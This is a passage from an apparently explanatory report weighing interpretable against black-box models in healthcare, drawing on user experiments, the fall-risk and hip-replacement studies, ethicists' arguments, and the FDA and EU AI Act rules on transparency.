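*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw a black box. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave nearly all the same predictions.

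People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its advice more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that people follow a model's advice more closely when they can read the model.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and essentially disappeared in the fourth, when a message pointed out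 the unusual number of bathrooms.

Doctors may behave differently from lay people pricing apartments, but the experiments suggest that q can be low and that showing a model's users its formula can distract them and even reduce q. Reading the formula did help the researchers check the model. They could easily see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. They note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

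In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, the best-known test with clinicians, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or the lung disease COPD. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

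About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray influenced each prediction. For biased predictions, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the 73.0% clinicians achieved without AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
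| **Biased model** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps seemed to reduce the harm from biased predictions by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval for this effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2. In the invented hospital, five more true positives would raise accuracy by 0.5 points, and 45 fewer false alarms would raise it by 4.5. The interval includes both figures, so even a trial of this size can't show whether explanations help enough to make up for either loss in accuracy.

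The trial does show how much accuracy can fall when clinicians follow a faulty model. Using the figures for predictions alone, AI would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one in five predictions had this kind of bias (2.9 / 14.2). But the trial tested heat maps, which are post hoc explanations of images. It didn't test points cards, and a clinician might more easily notice the fault in a card that added many points for pneumonia to everyone over 80.

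Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports on a newer experiment on skin disease in which incorrect AI advice didn't mislead primary care clinicians, who did best with the prediction alone. Plain-language explanations from a language model improved their accuracy less than other types of explanation did. Non-experts trusted the plain-language explanations whether they were right or wrong. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's advice against it. The skin disease and respiratory studies used different tasks and different kinds of errors, so it isn't clear why the clinicians in the respiratory study were so much easier to mislead.

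Other studies have found small or mixed effects:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with an added explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.
- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped them most, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.
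- *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but all the advice in the study was correct. The result therefore can't show whether the explanations improved people's judgment or only made them more willing to agree.

The closest evidence for data in tables comes mostly from finance. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of eight versions of SHAP reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy, but three raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by about 50% to 60%. That could make mistakes harder to catch, because confident reviewers have less reason to check their decisions.

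None of these experiments gave doctors a readable model of health records and tested whether they caught more errors than doctors with a black box. Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same predictions, including some planted mistakes. Without such a trial, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will correct a readable model as they use it.

Some other ways of helping people catch mistakes don't require a less accurate model. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first may stop them from relying too heavily on the model. In a simulated diagnosis task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system. Both methods work with a black box, so a readable model has to do better than a black box used with these precautions.

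### What clinicians want to know

Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use a prediction and act on it in their own work, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left it to institutions to ensure the systems were trustworthy, but said they had little support for dealing with errors.

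*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes similar priorities in an expert group that discussed models for predicting heart attacks. Clinicians cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval than about technical details, but they also wanted to know which features the model used. *To explain or not to explain?* cites an argument that health professionals would rather use information from trustworthy sources effectively than completely understand how it was produced.

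These groups are small, and the information people ask for isn't necessarily what helps them make better decisions. But if most clinicians don't want to study a model in detail, a hospital that accepts lower accuracy for a readable model needs to give someone else the job of reading it. Otherwise, the hospital loses accuracy and may get very little in return.

### Generating hypotheses and auditing data

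When researchers use a model to look for hypotheses, nobody treats patients based on its predictions, so lower accuracy does no direct harm. Even if a black box could predict a clinical finding perfectly, a drug safety team would have no lead to follow unless it could find out which drug the model relied on. Readable patterns are the better choice here, even if they predict poorly.

The main drawback is the time spent on false leads. If checking a pattern takes a day and one in 50 patterns is real, each discovery takes 50 days of work on average. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how important the discoveries are, and a higher AUC wouldn't necessarily reduce the work. Unsupervised mining is also hardest to replace when the goal is discovery, because a supervised model can find only links to an outcome someone has already chosen.

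A hospital can look for faults in its data without giving up any accuracy if it trains a readable model on the same records as the black box and still uses the black box for predictions. Some faults are easy to recognize once someone looks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Those visits may well be an accurate sign that a patient is dying, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed.

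An audit like this finds faults in the records more reliably than faults in the black box, because the black box may have learned something different from the readable model. The hospital can check for some of the black box's faults by changing one entry at a time and seeing how the predictions change.

### Ranking patients for a fixed treatment

Some decisions require only a prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare taking an umbrella with paying for a rain dance. People can decide whether to take an umbrella from the chance of rain alone, but before paying for a dance they need to know whether dancing causes rain.

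The paper expresses this as:

dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome and π is the payoff. The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome. For example, an umbrella is worth more when it rains. The second term measures how much the action changes the outcome and how much that change is worth. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so the second term is zero and a good forecast is enough.

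Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good for someone who dies soon afterwards. The team studied 98,090 people who had these operations in 2010 while on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They used 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims to predict who would die between 1 and 12 months after surgery.

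Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period. Among held-out patients, 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk died. For the riskiest 1%, the paper gives 43.5% in its table and 56% in its text. The researchers estimate that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at medium risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare. It would also delay operations for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

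Reading the model wouldn't settle whether that is fair. It also wouldn't add much to the prediction, because doctors can see that the operation may come too late without knowing why the patient is likely to die. For decisions like this, a hospital should usually choose the model with the highest net benefit on its own recent patients, provided the outcome doesn't depend much on the treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month partly because the surgery itself might have caused them.

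Even this example didn't need a complicated black box. The team used logistic regression with a penalty that can drop weak predictors. A formula built from thousands of candidate facts may still be too long to read comfortably, but it is much simpler than a neural network.

### Readable models that learn from the outcome

As the Swedish diabetes study showed, a readable formula trained on the outcome can predict much better than patterns mined without it. The accuracy a hospital gives up for readability is therefore the gap between the best supervised readable model and the black box, and that gap is often small.

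*An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* shows how a hospital can improve a readable tool without changing how nurses use it. Nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals already scored each patient on 18 items, such as age and medication. The researchers kept the items and cut-offs but recalculated the points. They didn't allow negative points, and in some categories a more serious level had to score at least as many points as a less serious one.

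The old tool had an AUC of 0.86. The new points raised it to 0.90, and adding 22 facts from the health record raised it to 0.91. XGBoost reached 0.94 with the same extra facts. At one cut-off, the old tool and the expanded readable one both identified 95% of high-risk patients, but the old tool gave false alarms for 46% of low-risk patients and the expanded one for 33%. In the study's mix of patients, that is about 77 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients.

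XGBoost's remaining lead of 0.03 may come partly from predicting what nurses would do rather than which patients would fall. Only 0.92% of hospital stays included a fall, so the researchers mostly defined high-risk patients as those for whom nurses had repeatedly taken many preventive measures. By this definition, 108 of the 498 stays with a fall counted as low risk. The readable model was also less sensitive to changes in how the researchers defined high risk. On this evidence, a hospital that wants to prevent falls would have little reason to replace its familiar scorecard with XGBoost.

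### Choosing a treatment

Reading a model can be much more valuable when the model influences who gets treatment, because net benefit calculated from past records may be wrong. For example, correcting how the pneumonia models scored asthma could make them safer while lowering their measured accuracy. In such cases, some of the accuracy that a readable model loses comes from a pattern that the hospital shouldn't use.

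In the earlier formula, h is large for a fault like this, and testing on held-out patients won't reveal the fault. A hospital should therefore be willing to give up more accuracy for a model that doctors can check before use. If doctors can't check the model, the hospital shouldn't use a prediction of survival under past care to decide who can go without treatment.

But researchers can't tell which treatment is best just by reading a model. The diabetes formula described earlier could help choose between drugs because its data came from randomized trials, and a black box trained on the same trials would have had the same advantage. With only ordinary health records, researchers need a separate study of cause and effect, whichever type of model they use.

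### Moving to a new hospital

A large hospital with reliable outcome data can test both models before choosing one, but a small hospital may have too few cases to do so. If its records include only ten patients with the disease and a model finds eight of them, the estimated detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the model has failed.

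Such a hospital may have more to gain from a readable model, because its staff can compare the model with local practice even when they have too few patients to test it. For example, they might notice that the model gives points for a blood test that their hospital orders for everyone. They could ask the developers to remove that item and refit the model on the original data, then keep checking its predictions as new outcomes come in. If nobody at the hospital has the time or knowledge to do this, a readable model offers much less protection.

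## On what grounds do ethicists, the public and regulators accept opaque models?

People may object to making decisions about patients with a model that nobody can read, even when that model has the higher net benefit. Ethicists who defend black boxes mostly do so on the condition that they have been thoroughly tested. Members of the public like explanations, but tend to choose accuracy in healthcare when they can't have both. US and EU rules call for information about how a system works and how well it performs, but neither set of rules requires an interpretable model.

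### Medicine already uses treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London set out the best-known defence of opaque models in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes two of his examples but argues against his conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London argues that patients care more about whether something works than whether their doctor knows why. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that offset the risk.

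A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Many researchers expected high doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer. In a large US trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and vitamin A were more likely to get the disease and more likely to die than those who didn't take them.

But the comparison with drugs has a weakness. A drug trial measures a drug's effect by comparing people who take it with people who don't, while an AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients under existing care. The pneumonia models of the 1990s ranked patients well, but could still have led doctors to send people with asthma home, where they might have died. The equivalent of a drug trial for a model would randomly assign some doctors to use it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. London accepts that a high AUC isn't enough, and wants trials against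 standard care and limits on using models for untested tasks.

Some ethicists compare black boxes with doctors. Hatherley and colleagues cite Zerilli and others, who point out that people are often wrong about their own reasoning and make up reasons afterwards. If we accept this in doctors, it may seem unfair to demand more of software. However, there are good reasons to hold software to a stricter standard. A doctor can answer follow-up questions and take responsibility for a mistake. A faulty model can also repeat one mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. Hatherley and colleagues accept that comparisons with doctors count against a ban on opaque models, but think hospitals may still have reason to prefer readable ones.

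### Accuracy and benefit can come apart

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a prediction helps patients only through what people do with it. Experts sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would improve their results. This algorithm aversion is more common when people have seen the algorithm make a mistake or can't tell how it works. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if doctors' preference for readable models is only a prejudice, developers may have to respect it to get their systems used.

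As the invented hospital example showed, a fairly small difference in how often doctors follow the two models could be enough for patients to do better with the less accurate one. But Hatherley and colleagues don't cite a trial in which this happened, and in the apartment-price experiments, people followed a readable model no more closely than an opaque one.

There is better evidence that clinicians *say* they trust explainable systems more. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imagined AI systems. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with 0.10 for stated accuracy. The effect of accuracy partly depends on how much it varied between the scenarios, since few people would rate a system differently for being right 92% of the time instead of 90%.

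In the same study, a familiar interface had an effect of 0.71 and agreement among colleagues had an effect of 0.64, both slightly larger than that of explainability. A hospital might therefore be able to persuade doctors to accept a black box through training and the support of respected colleagues, instead of giving up accuracy. But more trust isn't always better, because doctors who trust a faulty model will follow its mistakes.

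Some clinicians care less about accuracy because they plan to check the results themselves. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said the AI "doesn't have to be very accurate". That is reasonable if pathologists still look at the whole image, but not if they start to skip the areas the system doesn't flag.

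The two sides agree on more than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London objects to a blanket preference for simple models, and Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accurate ones. They differ mainly on what a hospital should do when nobody has run a trial. London would have it choose the more accurate model unless someone shows that the simpler one has other benefits. Hatherley and colleagues think greater accuracy alone doesn't justify choosing the black box. If a readable model is just as accurate, as Rudin expects for most data in tables, the hospital doesn't have to choose between accuracy and transparency.

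### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, defend opaque models with computational reliabilism. On this view, people can be justified in believing a result if the process that produced it is usually right, even if they can't follow the process. Most people trust a digital thermometer for this reason. Evidence of reliability comes from testing the software and its results, checking that the results hold up when conditions change, reviewing the software's record of success and failure, and drawing on expert knowledge.

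This account explains well why someone might believe a prediction, but a process that is reliable for one question may be unreliable for another. The pneumonia models reliably predicted who would die with the usual care, but not who would be safe at home.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable result doesn't by itself justify acting on it, so doctors must still decide what to do. This is harder if they don't know what information the model has already used. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient stopped taking a blood thinner yesterday. If the model's data are a week old, the doctor should adjust the predicted risk, but if the model already has this information, an adjustment would count it twice. The doctor needs a dated list of the model's inputs to know which is the case, but doesn't need the model to be interpretable.

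### When an explanation may be unnecessary

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that people need interpretability when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. In the pneumonia project, for example, the goal was given as "predict who will die" when it should have been "predict who will die if we send them home". Doshi-Velez and Kim make two exceptions.

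The first exception is for systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences. A clinic could use a black box to decide who gets an extra appointment reminder by text, since a mistake would do almost no harm. If the clinic used the same predictions to double-book patients who often miss appointments, some of them could wait hours to see a doctor. So whether this exception applies depends on how people use the model.

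The second is for well-studied problems where the system has been shown to work in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of software that prevents aircraft collisions. Models trained on health records will qualify less easily, because treatments and recording habits keep changing.

Long use can also make people comfortable with a fault. Doctors for years used the kidney formula that raised estimates for Black patients, before medical bodies rejected the adjustment. The formula's readability didn't prevent the problem, but critics could see the adjustment and argue against it. With a black box, someone would first have had to think of testing for it, as Han and colleagues did with language models.

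### What evidence can settle and what patients are owed

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better studies could resolve them. Others are about how hospitals should treat people.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| **How much accuracy does a readable model lose?** | Testing both models on the same held-out patients |
| **Do patients do better when doctors can read the model?** | A randomized trial |
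| **Will a black box keep working at another hospital?** | Local tests and monitoring |
| **Should patients know that a model influenced their care?** | A view about consent |
| **Should patients get reasons even if this improves nobody's health?** | A view about respect |
| **How much accuracy is it right to give up so that patients can contest decisions?** | A view about fairness, and an estimate of the loss |

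Suppose a hospital uses predicted risk of death to decide who gets a hip replacement, and refuses a patient whose predicted risk is 30%. The patient's record contains someone else's cancer code. If the hospital says only that the patient is at high risk, the patient has no way to find the mistake.

But the patient can contest the decision without an interpretable model. The hospital could show the patient the entries the model used, remove the wrong one and run the model again. If the predicted risk falls to 5%, the mistake mattered. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a prediction would change if a fact were different. It is more dependable than a ranking of important facts, because the hospital gets the new prediction from the model itself.

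Counterfactuals are less useful to a patient who objects to how the model works in general. For example, a patient who thinks it wrong to use race would need to know that race was an input before asking the hospital to change its value and rerun the model.

Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish explaining a result from justifying a decision. Telling a patient "Your cancer code raised your score" explains the result. A doctor can argue for the decision without being able to read the model, for example by saying "Recovery takes months, and many people at this risk don't live long enough to benefit."

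*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions based partly on AI. They may well help, but the tests described earlier found that such explanations can rank facts in the wrong order. A doctor could then justify a decision with a fact that hardly affected the prediction, and the patient would waste time contesting that fact.

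Patients may also have a right to know that AI was involved in their care. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a US law review article, bases this right on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a court case that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Courts already apply this idea when a trainee takes part in an operation or a different surgeon performs it. The article proposes that doctors tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors wouldn't have to explain the technology, and patients couldn't insist on care without it.

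This is a proposal, not current law. The duty comes from the patient's right to decide about their own care, so making the model more accurate wouldn't remove it. But disclosure alone wouldn't help the patient in the example find the wrong cancer code.

### What people choose when they can't have both

Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) held two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. They favoured accuracy in the healthcare examples, but in other fields they valued explanations at least as much. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to support London's view of what patients want.

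Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found something similar in seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants thought interpretability mattered more when stakes were high or resources were scarce. But those were also the conditions in which they put accuracy first when they had to choose between it and interpretability.

So people can value explanations highly and still not want to give up accuracy for them. Their choice probably depends on how much accuracy they would lose. Someone who would give up an explanation to get 20 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients might keep it if the black box correctly ranked only one more pair of people in every 1,000, as in the heart survey. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might feel differently after a hospital had refused them an operation.

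*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) compared doctors with "patient proxies", people who stood in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, and the patient proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones. This may help developers decide what to show each group, but it doesn't show whether either group would accept lower accuracy in return for explanations.

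A readable model that has learned only to predict can't explain causes. Counterfactuals have the same limit, and a patient could easily take "Your predicted risk would be lower if your BMI were 25" as a promise that losing weight will lower their risk.

Many patients may care more about having a human in charge than about getting an explanation. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports on a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than healthcare providers assumed, but wanted human oversight. A doctor can oversee a black box, but this protects patients only if the doctor has the time and information to notice mistakes. In Mingels and Penders' Dutch interviews, the information clinicians needed depended on their role and the situation.

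### The US test: can a clinician review the basis?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, and some software counts as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's latest guidance on programs that advise clinicians, dates from 29 January. By law, such a program is *not* a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
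- It works with medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers list the inputs and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that they describe the data and the results of validation studies, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. The FDA includes AI among the methods that developers might describe, so a black box doesn't automatically fail this condition.

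One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth condition because clinicians can't tell what information it uses, whether the data suit their patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The FDA therefore regulates the program as a device, but doesn't ban it.

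The developers could probably fix all three problems without making the model interpretable. They could publish the list of inputs, describe the data and use a post hoc explanation to name the main variables. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but it doesn't set a test of whether the named variables drove the recommendation. These fixes would be harder for a network like the one Rajkomar and colleagues built, because nobody could review 138,000 data points for each patient.

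A readable model can still be regulated as a medical device. The FDA assumes that clinicians don't have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, so software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device even if it only adds up a few points. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), points out that the FDA still hasn't said exactly which decisions count as time-critical.

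The guidance isn't binding, although the four conditions are law. Together they reward transparency, because developers whose software meets the conditions avoid device regulation. But clinicians' review then replaces the FDA's oversight, and experiments give little reason to think that clinicians reliably catch a model's mistakes.

### The EU rules and their new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A health AI system can fall into this category if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also do so if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage or health insurance pricing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set new dates for many of these duties in July 2026.

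| Duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency and human oversight** | Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| **Transparency and human oversight** | High-risk medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| **Telling people that AI helped make a decision about them** | Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| **Explaining a decision on request** | Annex III uses | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

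The transparency duty in Article 13 requires developers to make a system clear enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must supply instructions covering its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and override it.

Neither article requires that a person be able to follow the whole path from input to output. A well-documented black box with suitable tools for interpreting its results could probably comply. This is uncertain because the technical standards that should spell out the details are late.

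Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving patients a right to reasons. People can ask for a clear explanation of an Annex III system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision used the system's output, significantly affects them, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital could give this explanation without being able to interpret the model.

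The right also leaves out many patients. Someone whom an emergency triage system sends to the back of the queue could use it, but someone misdiagnosed by AI software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device could not.

Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, under the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so patients probably can't rely on the right in Article 86 before then.

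Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling an opaque diagnostic program to private clinics in 2027 might therefore never have to meet the Act's transparency duty if it never significantly changes the design. The European Commission can also limit particular duties for medical devices if existing device law protects patients equally well.
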